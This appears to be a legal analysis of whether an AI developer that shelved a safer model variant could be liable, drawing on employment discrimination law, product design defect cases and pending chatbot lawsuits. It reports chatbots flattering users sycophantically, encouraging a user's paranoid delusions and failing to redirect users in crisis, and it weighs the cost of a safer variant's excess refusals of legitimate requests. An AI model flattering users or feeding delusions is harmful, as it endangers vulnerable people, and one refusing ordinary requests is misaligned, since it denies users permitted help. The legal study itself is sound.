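Even under the office's reading, an employer could still face a challenge for keeping model A when B was equally accurate, cost the same and was ready to use. The office accepted that refusing an alternative with no downside makes a discriminatory motive more likely.

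### Private suits and state law

The opinion mainly changes what the federal government will enforce. The April 2025 executive order against disparate impact already applied to the EEOC and the Justice Department, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Neither document amends Title VII or binds a court, although judges may find the office's reasoning persuasive, particularly after *Callais*.

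Workers must first file a charge with the EEOC, but they can still sue if the agency declines to act. In the Maryland case, the EEOC and its state counterpart both declined, and the four women received letters allowing them to go to court. They then had to pay for their own lawyers and experts, which is a serious obstacle when the third step depends on technical evidence.

States have moved in the opposite direction. In December 2025, New Jersey's civil rights division adopted detailed disparate impact rules that cover automated tools, and New York wrote disparate impact into its Human Rights Law. New York City has a narrower law that requires employers using automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check them for bias every year and to publish a summary. The law does not require employers to look for a less biased tool or to replace one that scores badly.

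### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley and other job applicants are suing Workday in California in the leading test of how these rules apply to AI. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, and the applicants allege that its AI features discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. Workday argued that it was not the applicants' employer. The judge let the case proceed because the applicants had plausibly alleged that Workday acted as the employers' agent, as the law firm Maynard Nexsen explained in *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*.

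In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed applicants to join together on the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse nationwide classes for the other claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argued that there was "no evidence" its AI had scored most of the people who joined. It also said that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

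The court will not need to interpret "refuses" to decide the age claim. Federal age law has no third step, because an employer can defend a practice as based on a reasonable factor other than age, even if a less harmful practice existed. The June opinion does not cover age either. Workday argued that job applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under the age law, as HR Dive reported, but the judge disagreed and in July denied it an early appeal. A less harmful alternative could matter for the race and sex claims under Title VII.

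The job applicants suing Workday may struggle to find a less discriminatory alternative. On 1 June 2026, Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported a ruling that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data. If those tests compared different versions of a feature, the applicants, who are best placed to use the comparison, can't see it.

It may also be unclear whether the vendor or its customer refused the alternative. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", and each customer chooses which features to switch on and how to configure them. A customer that is offered a fairer version and leaves it switched off has refused it, but a customer has no chance to refuse a version that the vendor built and never offered. The same would apply to a language model developer and the companies that build products on its model.

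### Applying the test to a shelved variant

A developer that tested a safer variant and shelved it fits the word "refuses" better than most employers do. It built the variant itself, so nobody had to tell it about the alternative in an affidavit. The variant was also finished, unlike the Chicago officers' alternative. The launch of HH, the flattering GPT-4o candidate, fits less well, because OpenAI had only testers' impressions that the older version was safer. Those impressions might be enough under the loosest reading in the Boston case, but not under the strictest.

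The first step is harder to carry over because Title VII compares groups. A chatbot that flatters everyone equally has no disparate impact, however much harm it does. A safety law would instead have to specify how much risk, or how large an improvement over the released model, triggers the duty. "The model creates some risk" would be too low a threshold because every model does. The Justice Department made a similar complaint about employment law, where nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another.

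The two kinds of law also protect different things. People have a right not to lose a job because of their race, and the third step exists partly because refusing an alternative with no disadvantage to the employer suggests a hidden motive. A developer that released variant A probably wanted a more useful product, and nobody thinks it wanted more fraud. A safety rule would therefore have to treat putting usefulness ahead of safety as wrong in itself, at least when the harm is serious enough. That position is reasonable, but it needs its own justification.

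On the other hand, the constitutional objection to disparate impact mostly does not apply to a safety duty, because choosing a model that gives fewer instructions for fraud does not require anyone to consider race. The objection would matter for a language model that screens job applicants, but Title VII already applies to that use.

The biggest practical limit is the requirement that the alternative work about equally well. The test would cover a developer that released STAR-1 instead of the last SAVeR2 version, which was safer and refused less, unless that version was worse at something else, such as coding. It would probably not cover a developer that chose A over B, because B refuses more legitimate requests. It also would not have required OpenAI to go back to a version older than GG, because that meant giving up some capability. In both cases the safer model was worse in some other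 way, and employment law gives a court little help in deciding whether the added safety justified the loss.

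## Judging a refusal under product design law

Product liability law addresses how much money or usefulness a company should give up for more safety, a question that employment law mostly leaves open. People injured by a product can sue its maker, and US courts recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in a single unit, such as one bottle in ten thousand that explodes. A warning defect is a missing or inadequate warning. In a design defect case, the unit is what the maker intended, but the injured person argues that the design itself should have been safer. Releasing variant A when variant B was available would be a design choice of this kind, if the law treats a model as a product.

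### The Restatement test

State courts develop most of this law case by case. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarises it in books called Restatements, which courts may follow but don't have to. Under section 2(b) of the Third Restatement's volume on product liability (1998), a design is defective if the product's foreseeable risks "could have been reduced or avoided by the adoption of a reasonable alternative design" (quoted in Bradley's *Alternative Approaches to Alternative Design*, 2014) and leaving out that alternative made the product "not reasonably safe".

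Besides pointing to a safer design, an injured person must show that the maker could have foreseen the risk, that the alternative was reasonable, and that the product was unreasonably dangerous without it. They must also show that the alternative would have prevented or reduced their own injury. The developer's test of A and B would help, since it suggests that B would have avoided about two-thirds of A's harmful replies. Because B still exists, an expert could also ask it the injured person's questions many times and count the harmful answers.

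### Consumer expectations and the burden of proof

The test in the Second Restatement (1965) was whether a product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. That test works well for an exploding bottle but less well for a fuel tank, because most drivers don't know how safe one could be. Under the Third Restatement, consumer expectations are therefore one factor in judging a design and no longer a separate test, according to FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*.

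California kept the older test and added a second one in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978). Ray Barker was lifting lumber on sloping ground with a high-lift loader, a machine that raises heavy loads on forks. He had little experience with it. Co-workers thought the load was tipping and shouted to him to jump. He did, and a falling piece of lumber seriously injured him. His expert testified that the loader needed outriggers, which are arms that steady a machine against the ground. The defence replied that nobody should have used the loader on such steep ground and that outriggers would have made it do the work of a crane. The jury sided with the defence by 10 votes to 2. The state's Supreme Court reversed because the trial judge had told jurors that a defective design had to be "unreasonably dangerous" for its intended use.

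Under *Barker*, an injured person can win by proving that the product performed less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. They can also win by proving that the design caused the injury, unless the maker then proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In weighing the two, jurors may consider how grave and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had for the product and its users. The court put the burden of justifying the design on the maker because the technical evidence is mostly "peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer".

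The burden of proof decides the case when the evidence is evenly balanced. If jurors can't tell whether A's benefits outweigh its risks, the developer wins under the Restatement and loses under *Barker*. This matters a lot for AI models because much of the evidence is uncertain and the developer holds nearly all of it.

The consumer expectations test is harder to apply to a chatbot. Users may not expect it to endorse their delusions, but after enough news stories about flattery, some will. Under *Barker*, low expectations don't completely protect a maker. Tobriner cited an earlier case in which a jury could find a power mower with an unguarded hole defective even though anyone could see the danger.

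### Comparing the cost with the harm

Judge Learned Hand gave the usual formula for this comparison in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A precaution is due when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. (This B has nothing to do with variant B.) The Supreme Court of California described a similar balance in *Pike v. Frank G. Hough Co.*, about an earthmoving machine without rear-view mirrors. The law professors who drafted the Third Restatement's volume on products took section 2(b) from Hand's formula, as Twerski and Henderson (2009), in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, recalled. They left the words "negligence" and "fault" out of the main rule because many courts were attached to the language of strict liability, which means liability without proof of carelessness.

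When a court compares two designs, P × L is the harm the safer one would prevent, not all the harm the product does. Suppose people make 10 million requests a year like those in the developer's safety test, one harmful reply in 10,000 leads to an injury, and the average injury costs $100,000. All three figures are invented. The estimated difference between A and B in the test was 0.8 percentage points, with an interval from 0.25 to 1.35.

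| | Low end | Estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies that B prevents in a year | 25,000 | 80,000 | 135,000 |
| Injuries prevented | 2.5 | 8 | 13.5 |
| Harm prevented | $250,000 | $800,000 | $1.35 million |

If using B would cost $500,000 a year, the first estimate supports using B, but the low end of its range doesn't. The fairer retest in the sample log entry gives an estimate of $650,000, with a range from $90,000 to $1.21 million. The injury rate is even less certain than the test result. If only one harmful reply in 100,000 injures someone, the first estimate drops to $80,000.

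Most of B's cost comes from refusing legitimate requests, and those refusals are hard to price. If one request in a thousand is harmful, as assumed in the log entry, the 10 million harmful requests come with about 10 billion legitimate ones, and B refuses 300 million more of these than A does. For the total burden to be $500,000, each refusal would have to cost less than a fifth of a cent. At one cent each, the burden is $3 million, which is more than even the high estimate of the harm. But if one request in a hundred is harmful, B refuses only about 30 million more legitimate requests, and the burden at one cent each is about $300,000. The case for B therefore depends on how often people make harmful requests and how much a refusal bothers them, neither of which the safety test measured.

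An injured person's lawyer might have a stronger case arguing for the alternative the developer never tried, which was adding harmless examples to B's training data. If that had reduced the refusals, the burden would have been about a week's work and any remaining refusals. But the lawyer would have difficulty proving that it would have worked.

### What Ford's crash tests proved

A maker's tests of a safer design can show that the design was feasible and that the maker knew about the danger. Occasionally, these tests also support punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. The best-known example is the Ford Pinto, a small car that Ford wanted to sell for no more than $2,000.

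In May 1972 a Ford Galaxie hit a stalled Pinto from behind on a California freeway at between 28 and 37 miles per hour, and the Pinto caught fire. Its driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), Justice Tamura of the California Court of Appeal described what Ford had learned from its own crash tests. Pintos and Pinto prototypes leaked fuel in rear impacts at 21 miles per hour, but a modified car with a rubber bladder inside the tank passed at that speed. Another with two extra side members passed at 20 miles per hour, and vehicles with the tank above the rear axle passed at 31.

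The opinion also lists what the fixes would have cost per car:

| Fix | Cost per car |
|---|---|
| Side and cross members to stiffen the rear | $4.20 |
| A smooth axle housing, without bolts that could pierce the tank | $2.10 |
| A stronger bumper | $2.60 |
| Eight more inches of space to absorb a crash | $6.40 |
| **These four together** | **$15.30** |
| A shield between the axle housing and the tank | $2.35 |
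| A nylon bladder inside the tank | $5.25 to $8.00 |
| The tank above the axle, with a protective barrier | $9.95 |

The four changes together would have made the tank safe when a car of the Galaxie's size hit it at 34 to 38 miles per hour, which covers most or all of the estimated speeds for this crash. They would have added less than 1% to the target price. Moving the tank above the axle would have protected it at 50 miles per hour or more.

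The test results had reached the executives who approved the car. A former Ford executive in charge of crash testing testified that management went ahead with it to save money. An internal report also recommended delaying protective liners for the tanks of several models until 1976, which would save $10.9 million. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.8 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld that amount. It found enough evidence that Ford had acted in "conscious disregard" of the probability that people would be hurt.

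An appeals court reviewing a verdict reads the evidence in favour of the side that won, so the opinion describes what the jury could have found and is not a neutral history of the Pinto. The jurors never applied *Barker*'s comparison of risks and benefits. The Supreme Court had decided *Barker* only about two weeks before they began deliberating, and the trial judge told them to use consumer expectations alone. The rejected fixes therefore mattered most for the punitive damages.

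Ford objected that a safer design is almost always possible, so a jury could see "conscious disregard" in nearly any design decision. The court partly agreed. It said the maker must have disregarded a probable injury, not merely a possible one, but it did not think the trial judge's looser wording had misled the jury. The judge had also told jurors that the law didn't require Ford to build the safest possible car. Under this reasoning, a log entry for variant B would not justify punitive damages by itself. An entry showing that the developer expected eight injuries a year and kept A to save a trivial sum might justify them. An entry about 300 million needless refusals would help the developer.

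A developer might still worry about writing either entry. Under Hand's formula, a company should weigh injuries against costs, yet the court condemned Ford for "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits". The two positions are compatible because the fixes were cheap and the danger was grave. The formula also includes what users would lose from a safer design, while the evidence against Ford was mostly about what the company would save. But a company can't be sure that jurors will draw that distinction when they read a memo that puts a price on deaths.

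### The table saw and SawStop

Unlike Ford, which had tested its own fixes, the saw maker Ryobi turned down a fix developed by an outsider. In 1999 Stephen Gass developed SawStop, a device that senses when a table saw's blade touches flesh, stops the blade at once and pulls it down into the saw. He presented it to Ryobi in 2000. No major manufacturer, including Ryobi, had adopted it by 2005, when Carlos Osorio, a hardwood floor installer, badly injured his hand on a $179 Ryobi saw.

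Osorio sued in Massachusetts, and the jury awarded him $1.5 million. It found him 35% at fault, but this did not reduce the award because Ryobi had also breached a warranty that the saw was fit for ordinary use. The First Circuit upheld the verdict in *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc.* (2011), in an opinion by Judge Torruella.

Gass testified that SawStop, the proposed alternative, would add "less than $150" to the price of the saw, and Osorio's expert said that workers could still carry the saw between sites. Ryobi argued that SawStop would make the saw larger, heavier and more expensive. Gass conceded that wet or pressure-treated wood could trigger the device by mistake, and the parties disputed whether such a small saw could absorb the force of stopping its blade. The court held that Osorio didn't have to prove that SawStop was worth its cost. Jurors could weigh the price, weight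 and feasibility together.

By price alone, this case is much harder than the Pinto, because a $150 device would nearly double the cost of a $179 saw. Law360's *An Unreasonable Example Of Reasonable Alternative Design* (2011) asked whether the law now required the safest possible product even if that impaired its function, and whether an inventor could create a market through expert testimony. The second question is reasonable because Gass was both the inventor and a main witness. The first overstates the ruling. The judges decided only that a jury could reasonably find for Osorio. They did not decide that every saw needed the device, and another jury could have decided the other way.

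The case also shows how much more design law can require than employment law. An employer that rejected an alternative costing nearly twice as much would have a strong defence, because the alternative has to serve the employer's needs about as well, but a saw maker has to persuade a jury that the extra cost outweighs the injuries.

### What a maker can say in its defence

A maker can argue that the safer design was beyond the "state of the art", meaning the knowledge and technology available when it sold the product. According to Twerski and Henderson, most US courts don't hold sellers responsible for information that was unavailable at the time of sale, although a few do. *Barker* lets jurors judge a design with hindsight. In most states, then, someone suing over a model released in 2024 could not rely on a training method that researchers invented in 2026. The defence rarely helps a developer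 that set aside a safer alternative, because the developer had already built and tested that alternative.

Industry custom is a weaker defence. Ford wanted the jury to consider how the Pinto compared with the average car of its time. The court in *Grimshaw* held that custom was irrelevant to whether a design was defective, though the California Supreme Court has since allowed such evidence in some cases. In *Osorio*, an industry group argued that the easiest way to prove a design feasible is to show that it is already on the market. Torruella rejected this as contrary to Massachusetts law, which lets lawyers argue that an industry's standards should be stricter. An AI developer therefore could not rely on its rivals also releasing models like A.

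A better defence is that the alternative would have created new dangers. The makers of Barker's loader said that a seat belt would have stopped an operator from escaping in an emergency. Tobriner also discussed an earlier case in which the court asked whether moving a car's fuel tank would have made other, more common accidents worse. The same argument could defeat the case for variant B. If about one in 37 million of B's extra refusals led to an equally serious injury, for example because it would not tell someone how to treat an overdose, B would cause as many injuries as it prevented. No ordinary test could detect such a rare harm, so the developer would need other evidence for it.

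Finally, the maker can argue that the alternative is a different product. A Volkswagen microbus protected its passengers less well in a crash than an ordinary car, but the Fourth Circuit refused to call it defective because buyers wanted its space and low price. The Eighth Circuit reached a similar result for a bullet-resistant vest that covered less of the body than others but was cooler and easier to move in. It pointed out that if offering less protection made a product defective, nobody could sell sports cars or convertibles.

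Ryobi said the same about its light, cheap saw. It accused Osorio of seeking "categorical liability", or holding makers liable for a whole class of products that nobody can make safer. The First Circuit disagreed because Osorio had offered a specific alternative and both sides had argued over it at length. Variant B would count as the same product as A because it does the same things, even though its refusal rate for legitimate requests is 3 percentage points higher. A model that refused to discuss medicine at all would be a different product for a hospital, though perhaps not for a company that uses it to write adverts.

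### Whether injured people should have to prove an alternative

The requirement of a reasonable alternative design was the most disputed part of the Third Restatement. Twerski and Henderson defend it mainly as a limit on juries. If disappointed expectations were enough for liability, they argue, jurors could make a company pay for an accident that no sensible redesign would have prevented, and the outcome would depend on their "whim". They add that courts might start condemning whole kinds of product, such as alcoholic drinks, which they think only legislatures should do.

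They also say courts already require a safer alternative in practice, whatever the test is called. Their review of state law found 25 states that clearly supported the rule in section 2(b). Connecticut's Supreme Court rejected the requirement in 1997, but they found no reported case there where an ordinary design claim had reached a jury without a safer alternative. They make an exception for products that fail at their basic job, such as a new car whose steering breaks as it leaves the dealership. In such cases, jurors can infer a defect from the accident.

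Critics object that requiring proof of an alternative design restores the obstacles that strict liability was meant to remove. Bradley quotes the law professor Frank Vandall, who wrote that the requirement "contravenes the foundational policies of products liability law", and Patrick Lavelle, who accused the drafters of siding with special interests. Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, argues more moderately that consumers could seldom prove negligence because the maker held the evidence, and that the requirement puts them back in that position. Clune adds that it lets judges dismiss cases before a jury weighs the evidence. Clune would keep the comparison of risks and benefits but let injured people use the consumer expectations test as well, which about half the states have restricted or abolished.

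Twerski and Henderson's evidence from reported cases is weaker than it looks. A good lawyer will present a safer alternative even where the law doesn't require one, because it persuades jurors, and people who can't afford an expert may never sue. Some courts that say they don't require an alternative also don't require one in practice. In *Osorio*, the First Circuit read Massachusetts law as possibly allowing a finding of defect with no alternative at all, citing a case in which the jurors' only evidence was the snowmobile itself. Open Casebook's *Strict Liability and Product Liability* lists only two states, Nevada and Wisconsin, where alternatives play any part in the consumer expectations test. It also gives the requirement's defenders some support, since every state that compares risks and benefits, except New Hampshire, either requires an alternative or treats it as a factor.

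For set-aside alternatives, the dispute is mostly about access to evidence. A plaintiff who obtains the log entry for variant B has an alternative that the developer itself built, tested and costed, and could probably use it to meet the Restatement's requirement. If the developer kept no log, the plaintiff has to build an alternative from outside, without the model's training data or the computing power to retrain it. *Barker* deals with that case better, because a developer with no records would find it hard to prove that A's benefits outweighed its risks and so would have a reason to keep them.

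## Applying the design test to AI models: lawsuits and bills

The design test covers only products, so a person who sues over a chatbot must first show that it is a product. US courts usually treat advice and professional help as services, and a person injured by a service must prove carelessness. Courts also tend to reject product liability claims over the ideas in a book.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

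In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, people became severely ill after using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit rejected their product liability claims because it considered the guide "pure thought and expression". It distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. Sharkey (2024) points out in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that an AI system has since put someone in hospital by misidentifying a poisonous mushroom, and that it is hard to say whether its answer was more like the charts or the guide.

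The best-known ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind the Character.AI app after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had been exchanging messages with a chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character. Character.AI argued that its app was software and not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Both companies also argued that the chatbot's output was free speech. Judge Anne Conway let the case proceed in May 2025, writing that the companies "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM" are speech (quoted in Brittain, 2025).

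As the law firm Winston & Strawn explains, Conway held that the app was a product for claims that its design was defective, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. This distinction is easier to apply to an age check or a time limit, which changes how the app works, than to variant B, which differs from A only in what it writes. A developer could argue that a complaint about A's replies is a complaint about expression. The injured person could answer that fine-tuning a model on 40,000 safe replies is a design choice. *Garcia* doesn't settle which is right.

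It is also a ruling by one trial judge, who had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Conway refused to let the companies appeal at that stage, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Character.AI and Google settled *Garcia* and four related suits in January 2026, according to *When the Chatbot Becomes the Defendant*, by the law firm AWKO Law, so no jury decided whether a safer design would have saved Setzer.

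California judges have disagreed about whether product liability law covers social media, which raises a similar problem. One state judge decided that the law assumes "a product is a static thing" and doesn't fit a feed that differs for every user. A federal judge examined the disputed features separately and found them similar enough to tangible products. The state ruling could hurt people suing OpenAI, since the largest group of ChatGPT cases is in a California state court. Google has made much the same argument as the state judge, calling chatbots' "dynamic outputs" unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

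Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, would ask instead whether a company mass-produces the system and exposes many people to its risks. On this test, ChatGPT is a product because everyone starts with the same model, while an assistant fine-tuned for one law firm looks more like a service. This seems the better test for judging variants. A's rate of harmful replies is stable even though its individual replies vary, so a developer can measure that rate and compare it with B's.

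### What the complaints propose instead

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, and his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They allege that the company could have stopped dangerous conversations, sent users to safety resources and flagged messages for human review, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They also allege that OpenAI already used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material. That is a good argument that the alternative was feasible, although copyrighted material such as song lyrics is easier to recognise than a person in danger.

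The family amended its complaint in October 2025 to allege that OpenAI had dropped an older safeguard. According to the complaint, OpenAI's 2022 guidelines told ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, just before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly replaced this rule with an instruction not to change or quit the conversation. If so, the older rule was a finished, working alternative. The newer rule is still defensible, because a person in crisis who gets a flat refusal may feel dismissed and stop asking for help.

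OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It said that Adam had misused ChatGPT by getting around its safeguards, that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). In December, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The estate alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the son's paranoid delusions about her and that OpenAI overrode safety objections and cut testing short, according to a separate Fortune (2025) report.

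These complaints propose several kinds of alternative, and each one needs different evidence:

| Alternative | What the plaintiffs would have to show |
|---|---|
| End or redirect conversations about self-harm | OpenAI could detect them reliably, and ending them would help more people than it harmed |
| Keep the older rule to refuse | The older rule worked better than its replacement |
| Send messages to human reviewers | The reviewers could have acted in time, at a reasonable cost |
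| Test for longer before release | What the tests would have found, and what OpenAI would then have changed |

Human review would cost OpenAI about $144 million a year, by a rough estimate. In October 2025 OpenAI said that about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If each had one such conversation a week and a reviewer could read 500 a week, OpenAI would need 2,400 reviewers, assumed here to cost $60,000 a year each. OpenAI could probably afford this, but strangers would be reading some of the most private messages people write. An automatic cut-off would be far cheaper, and fewer people would see the messages.

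Longer testing is the weakest alternative under the design test, because it delays the release rather than changing the design. It fits better in a claim that OpenAI was careless.

### Where the cases stand

In February 2026 the San Francisco court took charge of twelve cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*. The lawyers had requested this for eight of them, five about deaths and two involving minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge there could be 50 or more, Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit about the Adams killing, but he ruled only on whether it should wait for the state courts (Daily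 Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

Other suits concern attacks by ChatGPT users on other people. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Michigan Public (2026) reported that families filed seven suits in April, alleging that ChatGPT was defective because it did not challenge the shooter or direct her to real-world help. They also allege that OpenAI had flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning" and failed to tell the authorities. OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss in September, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026).

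In a further request to dismiss on 7 December, OpenAI argued that it does not have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn. It also said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The plaintiffs claim that updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier to get. OpenAI disputes this, pointing out that the shooter complained about the newer versions after a series of "safe completions", replies that help only as far as the model judges safe.

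The 1,800 refusals help OpenAI less than they might seem to, because they don't show how often ChatGPT answered when it should have refused. They could also support the families, since a system that had refused one person 1,800 times had ample information to justify closing the account. A log of set-aside alternatives would record whether OpenAI considered a rule for closing accounts after repeated refusals and, if so, why it decided against it.

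OpenAI makes similar arguments in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says it had no way of knowing about the planned attack and had no obligation to alert anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also invoked the First Amendment, a defense that a victim's widow disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

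### The state suits

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its 83-page complaint alleges that the company's chatbot is unsafe, led some users to kill themselves and played a part in mass shootings (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). The state also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds. The states also allege that it released one model after another without enough safety testing and used sycophancy to keep people engaged.

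To win a claim about false statements, the states have to show that what OpenAI told the public was untrue or misleading. They don't have to show that a safer design existed, though a safer design that was set aside could still be important evidence. If a developer told parents that it had done everything it could to make a chatbot safe, but its files showed that it had shelved a safer version to keep users engaged, the states would have a strong case without proving that the safer version would have prevented any particular injury. This kind of claim would be harder to bring against a developer that had made no such assurance.

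### Why a safer variant is hard to prove in court

Suppose a family sues over variant A and obtains the log entry for variant B. In the developer's first test, A gave a harmful reply to 1.2% of risky prompts and B to 0.4%. If the user sent 300 such messages, and each reply was independent of the others, the chance of at least one harmful reply was

- 1 − 0.988³⁰⁰ ≈ 97% with A
- 1 − 0.996³⁰⁰ ≈ 70% with B

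B gives a third as many harmful replies per message, but it would probably have given this user at least one too. That weakens the family's case, because the family normally has to show that the safer design would more likely than not have made a difference. With 100 messages, B's chance of giving a harmful reply falls to 33%, and the same test result helps the family. The chance reaches 50% at about 173 messages. If the harm built up over many replies, the family has a better argument, because B would have given about 1.2 harmful replies in 300 messages instead of 3.6.

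Real replies aren't independent, since each one depends on the conversation so far. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A single-prompt test could therefore miss most of the risk and most of the difference between two variants.

Replaying a logged conversation on a retrained model is reliable only until the model gives a meaningfully different answer, because the user would then have written something else that no one can know. A rule that cuts off the conversation is therefore easier to test than a retrained model. If a filter would have ended the conversation at message 40, an expert can run it on the first 40 messages exactly as the user wrote them. The logs for these tests may be available. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, a federal judge refused to seal the shooter's chats as a whole and allowed only narrow redactions.

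The expert still can't say what the user would have done next. The user might have called a friend, opened a new chat or moved to another company's chatbot. In *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. That count is evidence of what Mathias read, but it can't establish what he would have done if he hadn't read those words. Defendants can also argue that a suicide or a crime is the person's own act. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that negligence and wrongful death claims will depend largely on causation.

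User choices don't automatically excuse a company, though. Sharkey cites *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, in which the Supreme Court held that a turbine maker could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. Predictable behaviour by users is comparable to those added parts. A developer whose tests include messages from people in crisis would struggle to argue that it didn't expect users to send them.

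Only the developer can rerun B, because nobody else has it. An accurate rerun also needs the system prompt, the filters and any stored memories from that day. A court can order a company to preserve all this once a suit begins, but by then the company may have deleted the variant. A trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a developer could easily keep every variant important enough for a full log entry.

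### Three sets of rules

Legislators have proposed changes to these rules in the United States, and the EU has already adopted some. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in 2025. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill that any state could adopt. The EU's product liability directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

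| | AI LEAD Act | Model bill | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an AI model a product? | Yes | Yes, if it is a "frontier" model | Yes, as software |
| Must the injured person prove a safer design? | Yes, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable" | Depends on the state's existing law | No |
| Must the developer keep records? | No | Yes, for at least six years | No general duty |
| What if evidence is missing? | No special rule | The court may assume it would have hurt the developer | The court presumes a defect if the developer withholds evidence it has |

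The AI LEAD Act copies the main part of the Third Restatement's test. It also takes from the Restatement an exception for manifestly unreasonable designs, which the Restatement illustrates with an exploding novelty cigar. Few general chatbots have so little use, so most people suing over one would need to show that a safer alternative design existed. The bill also lets a court infer a defect when the harm is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. That might help someone whose AI agent deleted their files, but it would probably be less help in a suicide case, because suicide has many causes.

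The bill defines "design" to include the choice of training data, fine-tuning and testing. A developer that never tested for flattery could therefore have been careless in its *design*, so the definition effectively imposes part of a search duty. The bill attaches the requirement to prove an alternative to claims that the developer failed to take reasonable care. A separate clause makes developers strictly liable for products in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", however careful they were, and doesn't mention alternatives. Read literally, that clause might let an injured person avoid the requirement. A court might not accept that reading, because the requirement would then have little effect.

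The model bill covers records more fully. Courts would consider whether a developer had documented its tests and "any decisions to release notwithstanding identified risks". If the developer couldn't produce its records, the court could draw an *adverse inference*, meaning it could assume that the missing records would have hurt the developer's case. These provisions would cover the decision to release A despite its harmful replies. It is less clear that they would cover B, because the bill covers records about the model that caused the harm. The bill also doesn't require developers to keep a copy of any variant. Adding "and any safer alternative considered" to the clause on release decisions would extend it to records about B, and another sentence could require developers to preserve the models themselves.

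Under the EU directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. An injured person who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claim is likely to be right. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, which many chatbot cases would involve.

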